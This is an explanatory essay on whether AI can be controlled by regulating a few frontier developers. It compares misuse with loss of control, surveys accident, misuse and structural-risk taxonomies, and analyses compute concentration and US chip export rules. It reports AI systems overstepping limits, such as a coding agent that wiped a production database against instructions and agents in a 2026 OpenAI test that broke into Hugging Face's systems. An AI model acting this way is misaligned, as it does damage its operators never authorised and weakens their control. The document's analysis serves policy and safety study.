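# Can AI be kept under control by controlling a few powerful actors? Misuse, and loss of control by well-meaning developers

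## What does it mean to lose control of an AI system, and how does that differ from misuse?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do large-scale harm through misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and an AI system does what that person wants. In loss of control, the system acts in ways that the people responsible for it did not want and cannot easily stop. Only a few organisations, the frontier developers, can train AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached, so a common proposal in AI policy is for governments to keep AI under control by licensing these organisations, inspecting them, or binding them by treaty. This approach is more obviously suited to stopping people with bad intentions than to controlling a system that its well-meaning developers cannot steer.

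### Models, weights and agents

A frontier model is a very large neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, which are learned in training, not written by programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes this process. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model useful, in large part through reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more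 likely. The scores may come from human raters or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check of the answer.

The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it, and once a developer publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", nobody can recall it. The developer has to learn how the model will behave mostly by testing it, because there is no list of rules to consult.

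An AI agent is a model combined with tools, such as a browser or a command line, and software that lets it take many steps towards a goal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the field as moving from models that produce content to agents that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. This matters for control because an agent may act before anyone checks what it is doing, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

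A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developer or user intends. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned to navigate well, but its behaviour during training would not have shown that it was heading for the spot rather than the coin.

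### How bad must it get to count as loss of control?

An AI system can be misaligned without anyone having lost control of it. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned, but it was harmless and its makers could switch it off. Official definitions disagree about how much worse things must get before control counts as lost.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works for their *Loss of Control Playbook* and found no common definition of loss of control. They propose three degrees instead. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. In one case they discuss that seems to fit this degree, a coding system wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, but the people in charge easily regained control. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult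 to contain, perhaps requiring great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The standard example is human extinction.

To separate the degrees, the authors use two measures. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both keeping the system from doing more and halting whatever process it has already set off. They express both in money. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion. That is the $1 billion at which a US government risk assessment of 2011 counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. They convert a loss of D dollars into a score with a logarithmic formula:

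score = 100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $550 trillion thus scores 100, the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and every tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points.

The scheme is useful as vocabulary but rather weak as measurement. Of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios that Stix and colleagues found in the literature, only 12 had enough detail to estimate a cost, and four of those end in extinction. The least costly comes to about $30 billion, so none is a deviation, the degree that people have the most everyday experience with. The two measures are also effectively one, since Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both. The scheme therefore has no good place for a system that nobody can shut down but that has so far done little damage, which is arguably the case a regulator would most want to catch.

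Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly, in two slightly different wordings. In their summary, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the chapter on the subject, regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The second wording is clearer because it covers a system that people recover at enormous expense. Stix and colleagues had objected that "no clear path", which the previous year's edition also used, left it uncertain whether such a system would count. In the Playbook's terms, the chapter covers bounded and strict loss of control but leaves out deviations. It also leaves out what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI without any system escaping.

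Other definitions are much wider. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which arguably includes the case of the wiped database. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established by the UN General Assembly, similarly says control is lost once people can no longer count on being able to steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own.

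Some public disagreements are partly about what these words mean. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November 2026 that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A few months earlier, John Thickstun of Cornell University had warned against treating every such incident as "rogue AI". He told Anadolu, in *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, that the scenario in which AI rapidly outgrows human control had not happened. Both can be right, because Russell was speaking of particular systems that their operators failed to contain for a time, while Thickstun meant something close to the strict degree of loss of control.

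A middle definition works best for comparing loss of control with misuse. Under this definition, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, and that regaining control is difficult or impossible. Deviations that are easy to correct count as warnings. Loss of control is unintended when the developer did not want it, even if the developer was careless.

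### Bostrom's two agency problems

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject much of its structure in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. He borrowed the principal-agent problem from economics. It can arise whenever a principal has an agent act on its behalf. John Danaher, in a summary of the book for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, gives the example of hiring a helper to find and buy a house. The helper wants the fee, will not live in the house, and can lie about how many houses he has seen.

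The lying matters as much as the self-interest. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) draws on a standard result in economics: if the principal has all the information that the agent has, a suitable contract can make even an agent with conflicting interests do exactly what the principal wants. Conflicting interests cause trouble when the agent knows or does things that the principal cannot see.

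Bostrom saw two principal-agent problems in any project to build a superintelligence. In the first, the project's sponsor must make sure that the developers serve the sponsor's interests. The second, which he called the control problem, is between the developers and the system they build. LaCroix notes that the sponsor in the first problem may be a single individual or the whole of humanity. The proposal to control a few frontier developers is therefore an attempt to solve the first problem, with the public as principal and the companies as agents.

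Societies have long experience with that kind of problem. Shareholders pay managers in stock, auditors inspect the books, and courts punish fraud. It is doubtful how much of this carries over to the second problem. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the economist's remedies are imperfect even among humans and cannot eliminate large-scale risks. He also states the problem formally, in a model where a stronger party can take everything a weaker one has. Let s be the power of the person who switches the system on, and s_A the power of the system. A control problem exists when three conditions hold together:

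1. The person and the system have different interests.
2. The system's best outcome takes more resources than are in the hands of everyone whose power is s or less.
3. The system is the more powerful of the two, so that s_A > s.

If any one of these conditions fails, the problem does not arise in this model. A weak system with ambitious aims is no threat, and neither is a powerful one whose aims match its developer's. The developer's character is not one of the conditions, and a kind developer can fail to match the system's aims to their own as easily as a selfish one.

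The two problems are also connected, because a government with complete authority over a developer can control the AI system through that developer only as well as the developer can. For example, if the developer does not know what its model has learned, an inspector will not find that information in the developer's documents, even with access to all of them.

Two years later, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) drew a related distinction between the control problem and the political problem. The control problem is now how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to ensure that whoever AI makes powerful uses it for the common good. This pair does not quite match the earlier one. A dictator with loyal engineers has solved the first agency problem, and if the engineers are also good at their work, he may have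 solved the control problem too, but the political problem would then be at its worst.

### Good intentions and working controls

The two dangers can be set out by asking whether those in charge mean well, and whether the system does what they intend.

| | The system does what they intend | The system does not do what they intend |
|---|---|---|
| **Those in charge mean well** | Intended use. Programmers finish certain tasks 20–30% faster with an AI assistant. | Misalignment or malfunction, and at worst unintended loss of control. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. |
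| **Those in charge mean harm** | Misuse. A criminal group has a model write malicious code, and the code works. | Misuse that escapes its author. A group releases a dangerous system against an enemy and cannot call it back (hypothetical). |

Bengio and colleagues report that some studies found the programmers' gain, and they also document criminal groups' use of AI. The UN panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, states that no human directed the individual steps of the break-in. The last cell has no comparable real case, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the possibility that some actors may want to deploy an unaligned or dangerous superintelligence on purpose. Such an act fits both columns, because the group gets the release it wanted but nobody gets what they want afterward.

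The person "in charge" has to be whoever is directing the system at the time. A criminal who persuades a commercial chatbot to help with a fraud is therefore in charge of it, even though the developer wanted it to refuse. Otherwise every successful misuse would also count as disobedience by the system, and the columns would be uninformative.

The line between the rows is less sharp than it looks in the table. Korinek and Balwit (2022) give two examples in *Aligned with Whom?* that help locate it. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and removes race from the data to avoid bias, but the program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. Ted belongs in the top right cell. Mark builds a system that maximises the time users spend on a social network. It works as he intended, and he did not set out to polarise anybody, but he carries on after learning that it is polarising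 users politically, so he falls somewhere between the rows. Much negligence also falls there, including that of developers who skimp on safety work, which is one reason writers dispute whether "accident" is a fair word for the harm that results.

Korinek and Balwit call Ted's case a failure of direct alignment, between a system and its operator, and Mark's a failure of social alignment, between a system and society at large. They expect direct alignment to require mainly more robust engineering, and social alignment to require governance, because the operator's interests conflict with other people's.

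The same reasoning applies to control over a few powerful actors. Licences, inspections, staff vetting and treaties act on people. They can keep the most capable systems away from those who would misuse them, and deter a company tempted to do so itself. In the table, these measures move cases from the bottom row to the top, but they cannot by themselves move a case from the right-hand column to the left. That requires knowing how to make the system do what its developers intend, and a rule about who may build AI does not provide that knowledge.

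Controlling a few actors could also reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system. A regulator with authority over a handful of companies could order tests, limit the tools that agents may use, or make all the companies wait. How much this would help depends on whether the tests can reveal the fault, whether the limits hold, and whether anyone uses the delay to find a repair. The case for controlling a few actors therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from what people intend and how much comes from systems that do not do what well-meaning people intend. For the second kind of danger, it depends on whether regulation can make developers careful enough, and give them enough time, to gain control of their systems.

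## Is "accident or misuse" a sound way to divide the dangers?

Researchers often sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. This division separates harm that nobody wanted from harm that somebody wanted fairly well, but it is a poor guide to responsibility. Much unwanted harm comes from people who knew of a risk and took it anyway, and neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes what they did. A regulator of frontier developers has to deal with those people too.

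### From cleaning robots to structural risk

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. They left privacy, security, fairness, economics and military uses to others. To avoid speculation about superintelligence, they used a robot that cleans an office as their running example. The robot may knock over a vase because that is faster than going around it. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. Nobody wants these outcomes, but the designers may well be at fault, since the definition expressly covers people who "are not careful about the learning process".

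Three years later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called the split between accidents and misuse a prevailing approach and argued that it was too narrow. They thought both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. The remedies then focus there too, such as guidelines for engineers and punishment for culprits. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and competition around everyone involved. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Their test is whether the danger would have stayed about the same if one person had behaved differently. If so, its cause lies in the situation.

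One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

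AI can also create structural dangers by changing the situation people are in. If AI made it easier to track missiles and submarines, a nuclear state might fear losing its ability to strike back, and so feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or being misused.

Structural risk soon became a regular third category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper on the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. Its systemic risks, however, are effects on labour markets and human autonomy, and it has no separate category for the pressure that led Uber's engineers to switch off a brake.

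### Krueger's objection

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that dividing the dangers into accident and misuse does harm when writers treat the division as complete and leave out structural risk. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a threat of human extinction or something comparably final.) He objects less to the words themselves, but he thinks both are misleading. "Accident" makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable, when he expects it to come from an obvious risk that developers did not take seriously enough. "Misuse" suggests a villain who sets out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Krueger's typical culprit is somewhat selfish and will accept a little more risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

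Several replies discussed what "accident" means. John Wentworth associates the word with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how he understands industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" is the word that implies nobody is to blame. Steven Byrnes added that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant, used the word in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Safety specialists use the word in much the same way. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters, counts accidents among undesired outcomes and distinguishes them from hazards, the conditions that can lead to such outcomes.

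There is also evidence for Krueger's view. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, defines accidents as failures that occur although developers have good intentions and follow "reasonable safety practices". Under this definition, a failure caused by a developer's carelessness is neither an accident nor misuse. The survey's own example, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, does not seem to fit. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside write in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that the launch went ahead despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws, and they speak of organisational negligence. "Accident" is therefore currently used in two senses, and Krueger is right that writers should say which one they mean.

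He conceded Shah's point about blame but made a more substantive argument, that talk of accidents leads people to think developers simply need to be more careful, when incentives will push them to be less careful. This is a claim about causes, and it would stand even if everyone agreed on the definitions.

Byrnes defended the contrast between accident and misuse because when he tells newcomers that AI might kill everyone, they assume he means that somebody will use it for that purpose, however often he corrects them. He needs a way to separate a catastrophe that the people who switched the system on wanted from one they did not. By the end of the exchange, he agreed with Krueger that "accident or misuse" is a poor dichotomy. He imagined two countries that each have AI systems fight a war for them, with humanity dying in the crossfire. The systems did what the generals asked, and neither side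 need be a bad actor. Byrnes still kept the useful distinction between what designers intend and what they never wanted.

Rob Bensinger considered a would-be dictator who builds an AI system to seize power and cannot control it. Bensinger counts this as an accident, because a person's intentions for an AI do not matter if he is completely unable to carry them out. This rule is good for predicting how the disaster unfolds, but less useful for preventing it. A licensing authority could have stopped the dictator by denying him access to the system, but that would not help against a developer who meets every condition for a licence and then loses control.

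### The ladder from intent to blameless accident

The law has finer distinctions than "accident" and "misuse", and Krueger included a slide about them in his post. The slide adapts work by Ashton, whose *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes a hierarchy of mental states in which blame increases towards the top. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have adapted, defines the top four of the levels below, and the bottom level covers whatever is left.

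| Rung | State of mind | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | The person's aim is to cause the harm. | A hacker has an AI system attack critical infrastructure (hypothetical). |
| **Knowledge** | The harm is not the aim, but the person is practically certain that it will follow. | The operator of a social network keeps a system running after learning that it polarises users (hypothetical). |
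| **Recklessness** | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. | Uber's engineers switch off the emergency brake. |
| **Negligence** | The person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it. | Researchers at OpenAI reverse a reward by mistake, and training runs overnight. |
| **Blameless accident** | Even a careful person would not have known. | KataGo, a very strong Go-playing program, turns out to have a flaw that lets amateurs beat it. |

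The social network's operator is Mark, from Korinek and Balwit's example, and the last two cases come from Hendrycks and colleagues. OpenAI's researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text when a code cleanup flipped the sign of the reward, and the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text instead. The Code reserves negligence for a gross departure from reasonable care, and a court might well find this slip too small. Uber's place is also debatable. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, says the crash could be described as an accident. A commenter on the post found it hard to believe that the engineers did not realise they were making the car less safe.

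The ladder gives a regulator names for the conduct that Krueger describes. The choice of name matters legally because, according to Ashton, criminal offences often require at least recklessness, while negligence is mostly a matter for civil law. The same kind of event can also move up the ladder as people learn more about the risk. Nobody could fairly blame KataGo's makers for the first such flaw, but a developer who now relied on a similar system for something dangerous, without having anyone try to break it, would have less of an excuse.

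Bensinger distrusts this vocabulary because a researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" may find no reckless feelings in themselves and conclude that there is little to worry about. The objection has some force against "recklessness", which depends on what the person was aware of, but less against "negligence", which the law judges by comparing conduct with an outside standard, whatever the person felt.

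It is harder to say when a risk is "substantial". Ashton notes that automation can turn a tiny chance of harm into a large one by repetition. If each task carries a probability p of serious harm, independently of the others, the probability of at least one such harm in n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it causes harm at least once in a million tasks is about 63%. A developer who judges the risk of a widely used agent one task at a time could therefore overlook a harm that is more likely than not to happen.

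Learned behaviour also makes the division between accident and misuse harder to apply. Ashton describes a Singapore case about trades that two firms' programs made at about 250 times the going rate. Because the software always gave the same output for the same input, the court looked at what its programmer had in mind when he wrote it. A trained model may do things that nobody had in mind, and then its developer's intentions matter less than which risks the developer knew of, or should have known of, before running it.

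These questions quickly got mixed up in the dispute over OpenAI's security test in July 2026, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards because it expected an isolated test environment to contain them. In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that switching off safeguards is a human decision. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel made almost the same complaint as Krueger, that the phrase "went rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University stressed instead that the attack was almost entirely self-directed. These views are compatible, since Shea-Blymyer was describing the system's behaviour and the other two the company's responsibility. OpenAI's *The Hugging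 Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue but now attributes it to misaligned strategies. Which rung the company was on depends on whether its staff knew, or should have known, that the test environment might leak, and neither description settles that.

Classifying dangers by what someone intended doesn't work when no person or group is accountable. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. They therefore first ask whether any unified group is accountable for the technology. If there is one, they ask what it expected and intended, and they have a separate category, "willful indifference", for creators who allow widespread harm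 as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that a single developer can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. If all the leading developers drift together, the idea of what a reasonable developer does may drift too, and a regulator who looks only for departures from normal practice will find none.

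### Sorting by cause, or by who is acting

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophes by cause rather than by degree of blame, adapting a scheme from Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). They class malicious use as an intentional cause and a race between companies or armies as an environmental, or structural, one. Organisational failures are accidental causes, and rogue AI systems are internal causes because the danger comes from the technology itself.

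Hendrycks and colleagues usefully split the old category of accidents into blunders by organisations and loss of control over systems more intelligent than their makers. Audits and a better safety culture may prevent blunders, but controlling such systems requires more technical research. They also separate blunders from competition. The Challenger disaster happened after the space race had largely faded, and Chernobyl was a state-run reactor, so a regulator should not expect carelessness to disappear when competition does.

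The four causes are less separate in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which a race leads a company to save money on information security, its model leaks, and someone malicious gets hold of it. An official who recorded only the final misuse would miss the race and the weak security, where rules might have helped. The word "internal" can also mislead in the way Krueger fears, because a system can go rogue only after people decide to train and use it.

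In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written at Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) name misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and warn that these overlap and do not cover everything. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) They group risks by the defences that work against them, which is sensible for engineers. But they define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, so a developer that turned its own system against the public would not be misusing it under this definition. They also leave structural risks out of scope, partly because a developer can do little about them alone. A government that adopted these categories would have none for deliberate wrongdoing by the companies it was trying to control.

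Richard Ngo would drop the line between misuse and misalignment altogether. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to carry out something harmful by itself. From then on, it will look much like a system that began doing harm without being told to. The technical work overlaps as well. Monitoring users requires much the same tools as monitoring models, and finding a hidden trigger planted in a model resembles finding a model that behaves well only until circumstances change.

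Ngo would replace the division between accident and misuse with the idea of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. It may be unclear who is in charge inside the group, but he thinks we usually don't need to know. The group's size matters more for policy. Publishing a model's weights looks dangerous if the worry is terrorists with bioweapons, but it might help the defenders if the worry is a state's weapons programme, which will have capable AI anyway. Considering size helps in judging plans to control a few developers, because a rule that keeps AI from small groups may give large ones more power.

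Some dangers fit badly into a coalition, though, because nobody is grabbing power. Uber's engineers were not, and neither is the agent in an example from Shah and colleagues, which overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A government's choice of tools also depends on whether a person or a model is in charge, since the threat of prison may deter a person but would not obviously deter a model.

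Reducing one of these dangers can also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI systems do what people want plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think better techniques could in principle avoid this. A model that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is safer when the user is careful, but it is also more dangerous when the user wants to kill people. Regulators therefore have to track misuse and misalignment separately, even when they use the same monitoring equipment for both.

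## How few are the actors who can build the most capable AI, and will they stay few?

The proposal to control AI through a few frontier developers only works if there are few of them, and if there will still be few in several years' time. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Only a few organisations can build the most capable AI systems.
2. They need scarce inputs to do it.
3. Governments can watch those inputs or withhold them.
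4. By doing so, governments can keep latecomers from building such systems.

Conclusion: governments can control the most capable AI by controlling a few organisations and what they buy.

The figures for 2026 support the first two premises fairly well. The third is truer of the United States than of any other government. The fourth depends on whether "such systems" means the best systems of the day or any system with a particular dangerous ability.

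### Five American companies and their Chinese pursuers

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest measure of who can build a frontier model. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the AI data research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in units of the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
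|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

All five are American companies or belong to one. The companies closest behind them are Chinese, including Moonshot, Z.ai (or Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba. Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that in late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led one widely used capability index with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between.

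That gap can close quickly. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another six months.

Staying at the frontier is getting more expensive. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and the company has committed roughly $50 billion to compute for 2026, about three times its 2025 budget.

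A single training run costs much less. Developers seldom publish the cost, but it can be roughly estimated from the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour, Grok 4's run cost around $700 million and Kimi K2.5's around $8 million.

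Becoming a frontier developer costs more than eight million dollars, because a newcomer also has to pay for its failed attempts. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its models.

### Chips as the scarce input

Frontier developers also need talent, data and ideas, but these are hard to count and cross borders easily. Chips are easier to track because they are expensive physical objects, so Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make them the main target of the treaty they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

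Several stages of the AI chip supply chain each depend mostly on one company. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them with machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet equipment that prints the finest circuits. Google relies less on Nvidia. It holds around 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* TSMC also manufactures Google's chips.

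Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies, so a government could restrain them through those companies.

But owning chips is a different business from building frontier models. Epoch AI also points out that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top developers. An owner with enough of it could supply another frontier developer or become one. Scarcity of compute therefore keeps out start-ups more reliably than it does very rich companies or states.

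China is the state most likely to try. In an October 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire described two separate supply chains, one running from American designers to factories in Taiwan and the other wholly inside China. He thought Chinese chips had probably stalled at an older 7-nanometre manufacturing process. He also stressed the importance of total computing power, which is the quality of the chips multiplied by their number, so a country can make up for worse chips with more of them, up to a point. China would need many more, since by Tom's Hardware's figures Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200.

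Chips therefore give leverage mostly to the United States. The US government has legal authority over all five leading developers and can make it much harder for Chinese developers to catch up. The Chinese government has no comparable way to slow OpenAI. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle stop new supplies, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running.

### The rule of November 2026

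American export controls have kept Chinese companies from buying the best chips since 2022, but some obtained them through smuggling networks, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Others rented computing time abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as data centres there served customers in China.

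On 19 November 2026, a US rule against this practice took effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *News and Updates* that the rule should stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out how it works. Suppliers and data centres anywhere in the world need a licence if controlled chips will give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles). The rule also covers chips already in a data centre if the owner starts using them to provide such access. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of how data centres check their customers, which helps it monitor compute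 as well as restrict access to it.

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, though American companies that report each month are exempt. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

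The effect on Moonshot is so far mostly a forecast. The company rents its compute and prefers overseas providers, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas compute, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to around mid-2027. It has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and it is looking for capacity in Europe.

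Much depends on whether Moonshot loses everything, which is uncertain because BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule also still allows computing power below a threshold equal to about 750 H100s. That is less than 0.05% of what OpenAI uses, but on the assumptions above, it could repeat Kimi K2.5's training run in a little over seven months. The rule is a bigger obstacle to training a new flagship model, which requires much larger runs.

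Its legal basis is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules, and that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers. American policy has not been steady either. In January 2026, BIS began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H100, to approved customers in China.

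The restrictions may also weaken the United States' leverage in the long term. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but that the pressure could make China's industry less vulnerable to such restrictions over time.

### How far behind are the latecomers?

Latecomers matter most to this argument when they publish their weights, since anyone can then run the model. The usual measure is the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well.

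The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, estimates performance with a method from educational testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results, and compares when different models reached the same ability. CAISI (2026) used this method and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The model looked only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report.

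The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement about the lag. CAISI included private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar split, with a lag of roughly 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. A developer can tune its model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimates are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

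The lag also varies by subject. It has averaged four months on Epoch AI's general index since January 2026, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists 6–7 months for cyber capabilities (finding and exploiting security flaws). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a cyber lag of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that the overall lag might grow to nine months. Nearly all of these estimates fall between four and ten months.

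### Cheaper training, distillation and theft

Latecomers can catch up partly because reaching a given level of capability takes less and less compute. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much compute to train, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Better algorithms and data contribute to such savings. The savings weaken any rule that sets a fixed limit on the size of training runs, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and that is one reason they would restrict some AI research as well as chips.

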